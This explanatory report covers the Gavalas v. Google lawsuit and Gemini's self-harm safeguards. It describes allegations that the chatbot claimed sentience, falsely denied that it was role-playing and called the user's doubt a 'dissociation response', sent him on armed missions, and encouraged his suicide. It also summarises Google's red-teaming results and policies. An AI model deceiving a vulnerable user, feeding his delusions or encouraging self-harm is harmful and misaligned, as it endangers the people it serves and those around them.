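# Google's response to the Gavalas lawsuit and Gemini's self-harm safeguards

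## Jonathan Gavalas's death and the lawsuit against Google

*Gavalas v. Google LLC* is a wrongful death lawsuit over the Gemini app, Google's consumer chatbot. Joel Gavalas filed it in federal court in California on 4 March 2026 against Google and its parent company, Alphabet. He alleges that over roughly seven weeks in 2025 the chatbot drew his son Jonathan into a delusion, sent him out armed on "missions" near Miami's airport and then encouraged him to kill himself. Jonathan died on 2 October 2025. In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google offered the family its sympathies, conceded that AI models "are not perfect" and said that Gemini had made crisis referrals many times. A crisis referral is a reply or on-screen card that points a user to a hotline such as 988, the US suicide and crisis line.

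Google uses the name Gemini for both the app and the language models that power it. Other developers also build these models into their own products. The suit concerns the app, particularly its use of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

Nearly everything public about the conversations comes from the complaint that opened the lawsuit. A complaint is one side's account, and a court does not check its facts before the case begins. Joel Gavalas's lawyers chose which messages to quote, and the Miami Herald noted in *Lawsuit* that they did not supply full transcripts or the context around the excerpts. The messages described below are therefore allegations. Police and court records about Jonathan Gavalas's life do not depend on his father's account in the same way.

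### Jonathan Gavalas before August 2025

Gavalas was 36 and lived in Jupiter, Florida. O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*, that he worked with his father in the family firm. According to the complaint, Google's systems placed 38 sensitive-query flags on his account.

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, described Gavalas to the Miami Herald as a golfer and video gamer with a sarcastic wit and no history of mental illness. The last claim helps the family's case because it supports the view that the delusion began with the chatbot.

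Records show that Gavalas was already under a good deal of strain. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026), a TIME report drawing on a police affidavit and court filings, describes his arrest in January 2025 on a charge of domestic violence battery, after his wife asked for a divorce. He pleaded not guilty. In September he reached an agreement that prosecutors would drop the case if he took an anger management course, had no contact with his wife, kept away from weapons and avoided another arrest. County records cited by the Miami Herald show that the couple stopped paying their mortgage a few months after the arrest. Edelson himself names the divorce as one reason the conversations with Gemini became intimate. None of this contradicts the complaint, though a jury deciding what caused the death would probably hear about it.

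### From shopping advice to the "missions"

Gavalas began using the Gemini app in August 2025 for help with writing, shopping and travel plans, and to talk about video games. On 12 August he started using Gemini Live, a voice mode that, according to the complaint, detects emotion in the user's voice and responds to it. That night he told the chatbot it was "way too real". The next day Google introduced a memory feature that let the app use what it had learned in past conversations. He then subscribed to Google AI Ultra, a plan costing about $250 a month, which gave him access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. He switched to that model on 15 August, according to International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*.

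Voice, memory and a more capable model all arrived within four days, and the family's lawyers say the chatbot's tone changed at about this time. Accounts of the complaint differ on which step came just before the change. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) puts it after his first use of Gemini Live, while the Miami Herald puts it after the move to 2.5 Pro. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group in Washington, told Chow that the memory feature might have been a factor, because guardrails seem to weaken as conversations grow longer. She offered this as a hypothesis, not as a finding about these chats. The three changes came too close together for their dates to show which of them mattered.

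The family says a romantic role-play followed, meaning a conversation in which the chatbot speaks as the user's lover or spouse, whether or not it is sexually explicit. Gemini addressed Gavalas as husband and king. He called the chatbot Xia, according to Edelson. The lawyers say he never asked for this persona, while a Google spokesperson has described the exchanges as a long fantasy role-play.

According to the lawyers' summary, reproduced in Wallman's *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide*, Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was a "fully-sentient" artificial superintelligence, that the two were in love, and that he had to lead a war to free it from "digital captivity". It also allegedly told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. When he sent a photograph of a car's licence plate, Gemini allegedly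 replied that it had run the plate and matched it to the people following him. The lawyers also allege that the chatbot urged him to buy weapons illegally.

According to the complaint, on 29 September Gavalas drove about 90 minutes south to a storage centre in Doral, near Miami International Airport, with knives and tactical gear. Gemini had told him that a truck would arrive there carrying a humanoid robot, which was to be the chatbot's body, and that he should destroy the vehicle and leave no witnesses. No truck came, and he went home without harming anyone. Some reports, including ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt*, put the planned attack at the airport itself, but the more detailed accounts agree on the storage centre. The Miami Herald reported that the companies and addresses in the chatbot's instructions were real.

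On 1 October Gavalas made a second trip to the same site, this time for a medical mannequin that the chatbot had described as its body, but he could not get to it. The lawyers allege that the messages then turned to the idea that he could leave his own body and join the chatbot. He wrote that he was frightened and worried about his family. According to the lawyers, Gemini kept encouraging him and did not get him help. eNCA's *Florida family sues Google after AI chatbot allegedly coached suicide* reports that he died at home on 2 October and that his father found his body days later.

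### The suit and its claims

Joel Gavalas is suing Google as the representative of his son's estate. His lawyers are Edelson PC, a firm that specialises in suing technology companies, and their complaint is 42 pages long. The case is No. 5:26-cv-01849 in the San Jose division of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. AI Law Wiki's docket summary, *Gavalas v Google LLC*, names Virginia K. DeMarchi as the judge first assigned.

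Published lists of the claims differ slightly but are compatible, since they sort the same grievance under more or fewer legal headings. AI Law Wiki lists only wrongful death through negligence and defective design. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Google sued for Gemini's alleged role in wrongful death of Jonathan Gavalas* (2026) adds failure to warn. The legal news service Mealey's, in *Father Claims Gemini Encouraged Son's Delusion, Suicide* (2026), adds a survival claim and a breach of California's unfair competition law, a statute on business practices.

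A wrongful death claim lets close relatives sue for their own losses when someone else's wrongful conduct caused a death. A survival claim belongs to the estate and covers harm the dead person suffered and could have sued over had he lived. Joel Gavalas wants both kinds of damages, for the loss of his son's companionship and for his son's pain and suffering, and has asked for a jury, Chow reported.

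To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, failed to meet it and thereby caused the harm. The law has not settled whether chatbot developers owe their users this duty. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told the Miami Herald when the suit began that no common law rulings yet set expectations for how developers should design these products, warn customers or respond to troubling exchanges. She said a court will eventually have to decide whether companies such as Google and OpenAI owe their users any duty to raise an alert.

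A design defect is a danger in every unit of a product that results from how the company designed it. A design defect claim can rest on strict liability. According to the law firm Abramson Smith Waldsmith, the plaintiff then doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, only that the product had a defect when it left the maker and that the defect caused the injury. Failure to warn is a related claim that the maker did not tell users about a danger they needed to know about.

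The family's case is mainly about how Google designed Gemini. *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, from CBS News, quotes their lawyers as writing that Gemini's behaviour "was not a malfunction". They allege that Google built the chatbot to "never break character" and to keep people engaged through emotional dependency. This is a much stronger charge than saying that a safeguard failed. ("Safeguard" here covers anything meant to prevent harmful output or get help to a user, including training, filters, warnings, hotline referrals and human review.) The design charge is also harder to prove, because quoted messages can show what the chatbot wrote to one man but not why it wrote it. To show why, the family would need evidence about how Google trained and tested the product, most of which Google holds.

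The family wants changes to the product as well as money. According to CBS News, they hope to make Google "fix" it for other vulnerable users. Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* reports that the family's lawyers want the chatbot to refuse all conversations involving self-harm and to carry warnings about psychosis and delusion. They also want Google to put safety ahead of engagement and to impose a "hard shutdown" when a user becomes psychotic or delusional.

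### The first suit of its kind over Gemini

The Gavalas suit appears to be the first wrongful death suit over Gemini, as Bloomberg Government described it on the day of filing. AI Law Wiki wrongly calls it the first to blame an AI chatbot directly for a user's death. Families had been suing over other chatbots since 2024.

Google and the founders of the companion chatbot Character.AI were defendants in one of those earlier cases, a wrongful death suit against the app's maker, Character Technologies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the suit go forward, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Chat GPT Is Eating the World notes that Google later settled its Character.AI suits, though it mistakenly describes the app as Google's own.

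Edelson PC had brought two wrongful death cases against OpenAI before it sued Google. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT coached him in taking his own life. The other suit concerns Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut whose son killed her and then himself. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT fed his paranoid delusions.

The alleged missions set the Gavalas case apart. Edelson describes it as the first case in which an AI chatbot allegedly helped to plan a potential mass casualty event. The firm has an interest in describing its cases as firsts, but O'Brien's report supports the substance of this claim. He called it the first such case to raise the question of what companies must do when users tell a chatbot about plans for mass violence.

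Another suit over Google's AI followed on 4 November 2026. The plaintiff in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) is a 13-year-old girl whose lawyers allege that Gemini helped her plan her suicide and hide her distress from her family. Euronews' *Parents sue Google after 13-year-old allegedly used AI to plan suicide* (2026) covered the filing two days later. She used AI Mode, a Gemini-powered feature of Google's search engine, on a school laptop, rather than the app at issue in the Gavalas case. The two suits share several legal claims, but her lawyers can also invoke a California law on companion chatbots that took effect in 2026, after Gavalas's death.

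### Dates

Entries for August to October 2025 that concern the conversations or the missions follow the complaint, as news organisations reported it.

- 12 August 2025: Gavalas, who began using the Gemini app that month, starts using Gemini Live.
- 13 August 2025: Google introduces the app's memory of past conversations.
- 15 August 2025: Gavalas, now on the Ultra plan, activates Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- September 2025: Gemini's messages call him its husband. Separately, he enters the pre-trial agreement in his criminal case.
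- 29 September 2025: He drives to the storage centre near Miami airport to intercept a truck, which does not arrive.
- 1 October 2025: He returns to the site and fails to reach the mannequin.
- 2 October 2025: Gavalas dies at his home in Jupiter.
- 4 March 2026: Joel Gavalas sues Google and Alphabet. Google responds publicly the same day.
- April 2026: Google announces new safeguards for Gemini, according to the law firm Wisner Baum. Late in the month Google has still filed no answer or motion in court, by AI Law Wiki's account.
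- 2 June 2026: Date set for the first case management conference, at which a judge and the lawyers plan the schedule.
- Later in 2026: Google files a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early on the ground that the complaint, even if its facts are true, gives no legal basis for winning. The family opposes it.

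## Gemini's written rules on suicide, self-harm and romantic role-play in 2025

By the time Jonathan Gavalas started using Gemini in August 2025, Google had published several sets of rules for it. The Policy guidelines list outputs that the Gemini app should avoid. The Prohibited Use Policy restricts what people may do with Google's generative AI. Separate safety policies cover the underlying models, and Google's staff train and test the models against them. The rules were fairly clear that Gemini should not promote suicide or give instructions for it. They contained almost nothing on romantic role-play with adults that stopped short of explicit sex.

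Written rules are weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves, but they give a better indication of which risks its maker had considered. If Google had a rule against an output, it had foreseen that Gemini might produce it, which matters in a suit about careless design. If Google had no rule, it may have missed the risk or accepted it, and its public documents rarely show which.

### The Policy guidelines for the Gemini app

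Google released its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* on 25 July 2024. Axios reported in *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024) that the release followed a string of embarrassing answers from the company's AI summaries, including advice to eat rocks. Google's stated goal is for the app to be "maximally helpful" while avoiding outputs that could cause real harm or offence. The guidelines list six kinds of output to avoid: threats to child safety, dangerous activities, violence and gore, harmful factual inaccuracies, harassment and incitement, and sexually explicit material. Google introduces the list with "such as", so it is not meant to be complete.

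Google's rules for Gemini list suicide under dangerous activities. Gemini should not produce outputs that "encourage or enable" dangerous activities that would cause real-world harm, and Google's first example is instructions for suicide and other self-harm, including eating disorders. The rule also covers encouragement, although the example is only about instructions. In 2024, Axios interpreted the entry as ruling out encouraging suicide, which seems the natural reading.

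Google also wants Gemini to avoid calls to attack, injure or kill people, and incorrect information that puts someone's physical safety at risk. These entries are relevant to the alleged missions near Miami's airport. If Gemini told Gavalas to destroy a truck and leave no witnesses, as the complaint alleges, that output probably did not comply with them.

The entry on violence covers "sensational, shocking, or gratuitous" depictions, both fictional and real. The entry on sex covers explicit or graphic acts, with pornography and erotic content as examples. Neither entry covers declarations of love, pet names or a pretend marriage.

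Google adds that "context matters" and that it considers educational, documentary, artistic or scientific uses when it evaluates an output. It does not explain how much weight these uses carry or which entries they can relax. Role-play, which is how Google's spokesperson described the Gavalas conversations, might count as artistic, but the passage only lists factors to consider and does not exempt fiction from the entry on suicide. Google also does not explain what the app should do when a user starts treating the fiction as real, as the family says happened.

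Google also concedes that Gemini "may sometimes produce content that violates our guidelines", especially when prompts are challenging. Making it comply is "tricky", the company writes, because users can engage with Gemini in limitless ways and a language model produces a different response each time. Google says only that it "aspires" to have Gemini avoid the outputs on the list. Lawyers for either side could use these admissions, which make the guidelines look less like a promise but also show that Google knew Gemini would sometimes break them.

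The guidelines cover only what Gemini should not write. They contain no instructions for when a user talks about wanting to die, so they do not require a crisis referral. The referrals that Google says Gavalas received therefore came from a safeguard that Google built but did not list in these rules.

Copies of Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* from September 2024 and August 2026 have the same wording, apart from a doubled word in the earlier copy that Google later corrected. Neither copy dates from 2025, but Google is unlikely to have changed the text in between and then restored it word for word, so these were almost certainly the guidelines in force during the conversations. Google had promised to update the guidelines as it learned more about how people use the app, but five months after the lawsuit began, it had not reworded the entry on suicide or added one on romance,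 sentience or delusion.

### Following the user's directions

*Our approach to the Gemini app*, a companion document Google published on how Gemini should behave, gives as its first principle that Gemini should follow the user's directions "within certain specific limits". The company calls its policy guidelines "narrow" and wants Gemini to decline fewer requests over time. It tells users that "Gemini is what you make it". It also says responses should be warm and should not assume the user's intent or judge their point of view.

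This is sensible enough for most requests, but it is less suited to a user who is losing touch with reality, because helping them may involve doubting both the request and the point of view behind it. Google gave one example of how to handle a false belief. If a user asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake, Gemini should warmly explain why the claim is not factual, give the facts, and then mention some popular arguments. The example shows that Google did not want Gemini simply to agree with whatever a user believed, but a well-known conspiracy theory is an easy case, and the document has no example of a false belief about the user's own life.

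The available text of this document is from August 2026, so its 2025 wording is less certain than that of the guidelines. The promise that Gems, customised versions of the chatbot, will arrive "soon" must be older, because they were available by April 2025. But the 2026 text lacks an example that Axios described in 2024, about whom to vote for in the US presidential election. Google has probably made some edits, though much of the document seems to date from 2024.

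The lawsuit alleges that Google optimised Gemini for "instruction following" and for staying in character over safety, according to the Miami Herald. Google's own documents partly support this, as they show that following instructions was a stated priority and that the company measured how well its models did it. The documents don't show that Google ranked it above safety, because Google presents the guidelines as a limit on what users can ask for. Neither document lists staying in character as an aim.

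### The Prohibited Use Policy

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* applies to users and places no duty on the chatbot. Google last modified it on 17 December 2024, and a copy from November 2025 still carries that date, so this text applied throughout the Gavalas conversations. Users may not generate or distribute content that facilitates self-harm or violence, or generate sexually explicit content, such as content made for sexual gratification. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

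The previous version was more specific. In the March 2023 text of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the ban on self-harm covered content that "facilitates, promotes, or encourages" it, and the ban on sexually explicit content gave "sexual chatbots" as an example. Google dropped both phrases in December 2024. It said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewrite added no new policies and did not change enforcement, although the new wording looks looser. If enforcement did not change, "facilitates" now has to cover encouragement as well. The loss of "sexual chatbots" matters less for Gavalas, because it was only an example of explicit content, and neither version restricted a romance without explicit sex.

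Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* is an awkward fit for a suicidal user because it treats harmful content as misuse by the user, so someone who asked Gemini for help in dying would be breaking Google's rules. In a July 2026 copy of a help page about the policy, Google says it looks for misuse with automated systems and human review, notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict the accounts of repeat offenders. The page doesn't mention getting help to a user in danger.

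The complaint alleges that the 38 sensitive-query flags came within five weeks and that Google never restricted Gavalas's account. It is not publicly known whether those flags were connected to this policy. A restriction might have interrupted the conversations, but it is a penalty for misuse and would not in itself have put him in touch with anyone.

### Safety policies and test results for Gemini 2.5

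Google has separate rules for its models and its products, as described in *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models. Model policies guide development and define what Google measures before a launch. Products such as the Gemini app also apply their own policies, which take account of who uses the product and give extra coverage to users under 18.

Google had set out the same safety policies for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Gavalas used, in two documents. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), from May, summarizes the model's abilities and limits, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025), from July, is a longer technical report. The first example under "dangerous content" is "promoting suicide", which is Google's plainest written rule against encouraging suicide. The example under harassment is encouraging violence against people. The July report adds that the policies apply whatever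 form the user's input takes, so speaking to Gemini instead of typing should have made no difference.

According to the same report, Google wants Gemini to fulfil the user's request and to refuse only if it can find no response that meets the user's goals without breaking a policy. When it does refuse, it should be respectful and make no assumptions about the user's intent.

Google tries to build these rules into the model in several steps. It filters some material out of the training data. It then collects prompts likely to provoke bad responses, corrects the responses, and trains the model on the corrected versions. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to produce responses that receive high scores. The scores come partly from a system trained on human preferences and partly from a "critic", another model that grades responses against written criteria. Before release,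 a group outside the development team tests the model with prompts the developers have not seen, and an internal council reviews the results.

*An overview of the Gemini app*, by Manyika and Hsiao, who were both senior Google executives, describes a check that the app also applies. Gemini drafts several versions of a response, the system checks each against the policy guidelines, and the app displays the best of those that pass. The paper mentions no check on the direction of a whole conversation.

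Google's published results mostly compare Gemini with an older model. According to the July report, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of policy violations on automated tests was 0.9% lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's in English and 3.5% lower in other languages. For prompts that included an image, the rate rose by 1.8%, though Google reported no egregious failures in those tests. Helpfulness and instruction following improved by 14.8%. In the May model card, Google reported a much larger safety gain for a preview version, 8.6% on text, but it had revised its tests by July and warned against comparing the two sets of figures.

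The report also gives results from automated red teaming, in which other Gemini models play attackers and try to draw out bad responses. Judge models score each exchange, and the attackers use the scores to improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the dangerous-content policy in 24.3% of these exchanges, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These rates show that a persistent attacker could still often succeed, but they are a poor guide to ordinary use, where most people are not trying to make the chatbot fail.

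None of these figures shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro would encourage a suicide. The dangerous-content score combines suicide with every other dangerous activity. The published safety scores do not cover romantic role-play, claims of sentience or delusions, and Google did not break them down by length of conversation. The missing breakdown by length is a serious gap for this case because the family describes a relationship that developed over weeks.

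Google's model card listed "over-refusals and tone" as the main safety limitations of 2.5 Pro, which still declined some harmless requests and could sound "preachy". In the July report, Google said that the Gemini 2.0 models had refused too often and that it had trained the 2.5 models to refuse less. Staff who reviewed the responses the tests flagged found that the real failures were mostly sexually suggestive or hateful content that users had explicitly requested, often for creative work such as historical fiction. So the problem Google discussed most openly in mid-2025 was excessive caution. This is consistent with the family's account of the company's priorities, but it does not prove their case. A developer can reduce needless refusals without relaxing its rules on suicide, and dangerous content had become less common on Google's own adversarial test.

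### Romantic role-play, claims of sentience and delusions

Google banned sexually explicit output, and that ban would have covered an explicit romantic role-play. It had no published ban on the non-explicit kind with an adult. It also gave no express permission, although a chatbot that follows the user's directions except where "narrow" guidelines prevent it will presumably play a lover if someone asks. That reasoning depends on the user having asked. The family's lawyers say Gavalas never requested the persona, and the published rules do not address a romance that the chatbot starts. (The limits that Google calls persona protections, which stop Gemini from acting as a companion, concern minors.)

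Manyika and Hsiao list "persona" among six known limitations of the Gemini app. They say Gemini might seem to have opinions or emotions, "like love or sadness", because it was trained on the language people use about their own lives. They write that Google has developed "a set of guidelines around how Gemini might represent itself" and continues to train the model to respond objectively, but they do not set out the guidelines.

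This passage is probably the most important in Google's documents for the romantic side of the case. It dates from July 2024 and was still in place in November 2025. *An overview of the Gemini app* had the same paragraph in its web version in August 2026. Google therefore knew more than a year before Gavalas died that Gemini might appear to profess love, regarded this as a flaw, and had written rules about it. The family's lawyers will presumably want to see those unpublished rules, which might have forbidden a persona like the one in the complaint or allowed it in role-play.

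In an April 2025 copy of its *Gemini Apps FAQ*, Google told users that Gemini "isn't human", has no thoughts or feelings of its own and can't replace family or friends. The same page advises readers to talk to a trusted adult if something seems wrong, so Google may have written this part with teenagers in mind. The passage informs users but doesn't limit what Gemini may write. Still, if Gemini told Gavalas that it was conscious, it contradicted Google's description.

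Given that contradiction, claims of sentience could fall under the Policy guidelines' entry on harmful factual inaccuracies, which covers false outputs that could cause significant harm to someone's health or safety. Google itself says a claim to be conscious is false, and the complaint alleges that Gemini's claim contributed to a death. This argument is a stretch, though. Google's examples are bad medical information, erroneous disaster alerts and inaccurate news about ongoing violence, and it was probably not thinking of a chatbot's statements about itself.

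The entry fits the alleged delusions better. If Gemini did claim to have traced a licence plate to people following Gavalas, it gave a frightened man specific false information about his physical safety. But the entry covers only individual false statements. No published rule instructed the app to recognise that a user had become delusional, drop a role-play that was feeding the delusion, or get help.

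Little has been reported about Google's internal guidance. In September 2025 the Guardian interviewed contract workers who rate responses from Google's AI, in an article reposted on casilli.fr as *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One of them, who had worked on Gemini since joining the contractor GlobalLogic in spring 2024, described comparing two responses to a prompt and marking any that broke the guidelines. She said raters received as little information as possible, or that the guidelines changed too fast for them to apply consistently. Either problem could weaken any rule, since human ratings help to train the model. However, this is one worker's account, and she was not speaking specifically about suicide or romance.

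Feedbagel's *Gemini AI Assistant System Prompt* quotes a text posted online as Gemini's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. The quoted instructions are to be honest about being an AI, not to feign feelings, and to correct misconceptions gently. The text would be more directly relevant if it were genuine, but Google has not confirmed it. It is also undated, so it can't show what instructions Gemini had in 2025.

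### Three outputs under the rules

Three hypothetical messages from Gemini to an adult user show how the published rules apply. The first gives a method of suicide, the second urges the user to die without giving a method, and in the third Gemini speaks as a lover who claims to be conscious.

| Output | Policy guidelines | Prohibited Use Policy | Gemini 2.5 safety policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method | Ban, by name | Ban, as content that facilitates self-harm | Ban, by name |
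| Encouragement without a method | Ban, through the general sentence on dangerous activities | Probable ban, though "encourages" is no longer in the text | Ban, by name ("promoting suicide") |
| A lover who claims to be conscious | No entry | No entry | No entry |

Google's rules are easiest to apply to suicide methods. The allowance for context might permit some discussion of methods in a scientific or educational setting, but it is very unlikely to cover giving one to someone who wants to die.

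The rules also prohibit encouraging suicide, but encouragement can be hard to recognise. Google did not define the term or explain how to treat euphemism. The messages at the centre of the lawsuit allegedly presented death as leaving the body to join the chatbot. Anyone who had read the preceding weeks of conversation would probably understand such a message as encouragement to die, but a filter that checked it in isolation might classify it as fantasy or religious writing. If the messages are quoted accurately, Gemini broke Google's rule whether or not a filter detected them.

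The third message breaks no published rule unless it is sexually explicit, or false in a way that could cause serious harm. According to the complaint, as quoted by ABA Journal, Gemini claimed to have a "fully-formed consciousness". Google's unpublished persona guidelines may have covered that claim. The published guidelines make no exception for role-play, so they would have applied once the same character began to encourage Gavalas's death.

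## Google's public statement compared with the quoted conversations

Google posted its statement on the Gavalas lawsuit on its company blog on 4 March 2026, the day Joel Gavalas sued. Only one of its seven sentences describes what happened between Gemini and Jonathan Gavalas. In it, Google wrote that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred him to a crisis hotline "many times". A Wall Street Journal reporter who reviewed the chat transcripts found that Gemini had done both, though it is not clear that it referred him to the hotline "many times". The transcripts also show that the story resumed afterwards, which Google left out.

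### The statement and later comments to reporters

Google sent its "deepest sympathies" to the family and said it was reviewing all the claims. It said that its models "generally perform well in these types of challenging conversations", that it devotes significant resources to this, and that "unfortunately AI models are not perfect". It also said it designed Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm, and that it consults closely with medical and mental health professionals to build safeguards. These are meant to guide people to professional help if they "express distress or raise the prospect of self-harm". Google promised to keep improving the safeguards.

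Google neither confirmed nor denied that Gemini had written the messages in the complaint. It did not mention the romance, the missions or the flags on the account, or say whether any employee had read the chats. Companies rarely discuss evidence on the day someone sues them, so not much follows from these omissions.

Spokespeople repeated most of this text to reporters and added that the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play, a claim the blog post doesn't include. One spokesperson told Chow this, and a company representative gave the Miami Herald a similar description.

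Some accounts of Google's response to the suit, including AI Law Wiki's, also mention $30 million for crisis hotlines. Google made that pledge later, and the statement does not include it.

### The Wall Street Journal's review of the transcripts

Joel Gavalas found the chat logs, which came to 2,000 printed pages, on his son's computer about two weeks after finding his body. The Journal's March 2026 report on the transcripts is available in To Vima as *Gemini said they could only be together if he killed himself*. The transcripts presumably came from the family, so they are not an independent record. But the reporter had no stake in the case and described exchanges that help Google as well as ones that hurt it.

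NDTV summarised a further Journal analysis, which counted more than 4,700 messages over several weeks, including over 1,000 in a single day. NDTV reported that, according to the analysis, Gemini tried to intervene at least 12 times and brought up crisis hotlines on "multiple occasions". NDTV does not make clear whether these attempts include the hotline suggestions.

Twelve interventions in 4,700 messages is about one in every 390. That ratio is crude, because many of the messages may not have needed an intervention. A more useful figure would be how many of the messages about dying or violence led to one, but that isn't public.

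### "Generally perform well" but "not perfect"

Google's claim that its models "generally perform well" describes average performance, so one disastrous conversation can't refute it. Google gave no failure rate, and even a low one could affect many people in a product with so many users. If a million people each had one conversation of this kind and one in 10,000 went badly wrong, the failures would involve 100 people.

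Google's statement linked to an outside evaluation in which Gemini 3 did well, according to Angelo's Fortune article *Google's AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love* (2026). Gavalas used an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so those results are weak evidence of how his chatbot behaved.

It is also unclear what Google meant by "these types" of conversation. It may have meant conversations about self-harm, which its safety tests covered at least in part. If it meant conversations with someone who is losing touch with reality, the claim has much less published support. Joseph Miller, director of the campaign group PauseAI UK, told Chow that for Gemini 2.5 "there was no testing about manipulation or psychosis". Miller is a critic of Google and would not necessarily know about unpublished tests, but the safety results Google published for the model don't include any on delusions.

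Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, objected most strongly to the words "not perfect". He told O'Brien that this was "something you say if someone asks for a recipe for kung pao chicken" and the chatbot gets the recipe wrong. He said it was not the right response when an AI leads to people dying and could have led to many more deaths. He also said the remark showed "how insignificant these deaths are to these companies".

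Edelson has a point about the wording, although he was speaking as an advocate and a company that has just been sued has good reason to keep its language general. Google admits that AI models make mistakes when it calls them "not perfect," but it doesn't admit that Gemini made one with Gavalas. The phrase also implies that whatever happened was an error, whereas the family mainly alleges that Gemini behaved as Google had designed it to.

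### Design and clinical advice

If the complaint quotes Gemini accurately, the chatbot did what Google says it was designed not to do. It ordered the attack on the truck and called Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, "the architect of your pain". International Business Times UK reports that it marked Pichai as a target in its invented war. *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide* (Jones, 2026) quotes a message in which Gemini described Gavalas's death as "the final move" and said it agreed with it completely.

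Google's statement described its intentions, so these messages don't show that it was false. Google's written rules did prohibit such outputs. But in their complaint, as quoted by CBS News, the family accuses Google of designing Gemini to treat distress "as a storytelling opportunity rather than a safety crisis". Edelson told Angelo that Google had built an AI that works out what is most likely to keep a person engaged, such as telling them that it loves them or that they are the chosen one in a secret war.

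Google has said that people have longer conversations with Gemini when they use voice, according to the Journal's report in To Vima. This shows that Google knew voice kept people talking, but not that it wanted them to become emotionally dependent or accepted weaker safeguards in exchange for longer conversations.

The claim about clinicians is hard to assess because the statement did not name them or describe what they recommended. The family's public objection is that the safeguards failed, and they could have failed Gavalas even if Google consulted excellent clinicians.

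Google says the safeguards are meant to respond when a user expresses distress or raises the prospect of self-harm. But someone who believes he is on a mission to free his wife may feel purposeful and may not mention self-harm. The complaint also alleges that Gemini itself introduced the idea of Gavalas leaving his body, under the name "transference". The safeguards could therefore have worked as Google described and still missed much of the delusion.

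That explanation does not cover the last day, 2 October, when Gavalas wrote that he was terrified and scared to die. NDTV also quotes him explicitly telling Gemini that he must kill himself and asking whether it agreed. By then he had expressed distress and raised self-harm, the two conditions in Google's statement.

### Whether Gemini told Gavalas that it was an AI

According to the transcripts described in To Vima, Gemini reminded Gavalas on several occasions that it was a large language model engaged in fictitious role-play. At times it also tried to end the conversation, but the scenario then resumed.

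Google's wording, that Gemini "clarified that it was AI", is weaker than what the Journal found. Gavalas already believed he was talking to an AI. His delusion was that the AI was conscious, loved him and needed rescuing, so a reminder that Gemini was an AI would not have contradicted it. The transcripts apparently also contain some reminders that the story was fictional, which would have contradicted the delusion.

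The quoted conversations also contain messages to the opposite effect. In August Gavalas asked whether he and Gemini were in a role-playing experience. Gemini answered "No", according to the complaint as quoted by the Miami Herald. It allegedly added that his question was a "classic dissociation response", which International Business Times UK describes as treating his doubt as a symptom of mental illness. This exchange is among the most damaging for Google because Gavalas was unsure what was real, asked directly, and received a false answer.

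Gemini later had more chances to correct him. When no truck arrived on 29 September, it allegedly told him that government surveillance had forced it to call off the mission. When a door code it had given him failed two days later, it said the mission had been compromised. Both explanations kept the story going after events had contradicted it.

The transcripts give some support to Google's description of the chats as role-play. NDTV reports that Gavalas became distressed and panicked when Gemini broke character, and that he quickly steered the conversation back to the fiction. He was an active participant, and Gemini was often following his lead. But people who know they are role-playing do not usually panic when reminded of it, and Gavalas also drove to the storage centre twice with knives. Joel Gavalas told the Journal that his son had once said Gemini had convinced him that AI can be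 real. Joel is the plaintiff, but his son's actions are consistent with his account. "Role-play" is probably a fair description of what Gemini was producing, but not of what Gavalas believed.

The family's claim that he never asked for the romantic persona should also be treated with caution. CBS News reports that he subscribed to the Ultra plan for "true AI companionship". It isn't clear whose phrase that was, but it suggests he wanted more than shopping advice. International Business Times UK reports that Gemini encouraged him to buy the upgrade, and according to NDTV, Gemini replied in kind when he expressed romantic feelings. He may have wanted affection from the chatbot without asking it to pose as his wife, and the published excerpts don't show who first proposed that.

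Edelson expects AI companies to emphasize the user's role in such conversations more, and told Chow that every one of these cases would turn into "a 'blame the victim' thing". He had some reason to expect this, since OpenAI had argued in the Raine case that Adam Raine "misused" ChatGPT. Google's statement did not accuse Gavalas of misusing Gemini.

### How often Gemini referred him to a hotline

Google and the family seem to contradict each other directly on this point. Enterprise AI World reports an allegation that Gemini did not activate any safety tools or refer Gavalas to a crisis hotline. The transcripts rule out the broadest reading of that allegation, that Gemini never referred him to a hotline. According to To Vima, Gemini urged him to get help and pointed him to a suicide hotline a couple of times during their last conversation. O'Brien also reported that Gemini had tried to refer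 him to a help line.

The lawyers' allegation may refer only to the very end of the chat. Enterprise AI World's account places it beside a description of that period, when Gemini allegedly did not disengage. On that reading, the allegation could be true even though Gemini had made referrals earlier.

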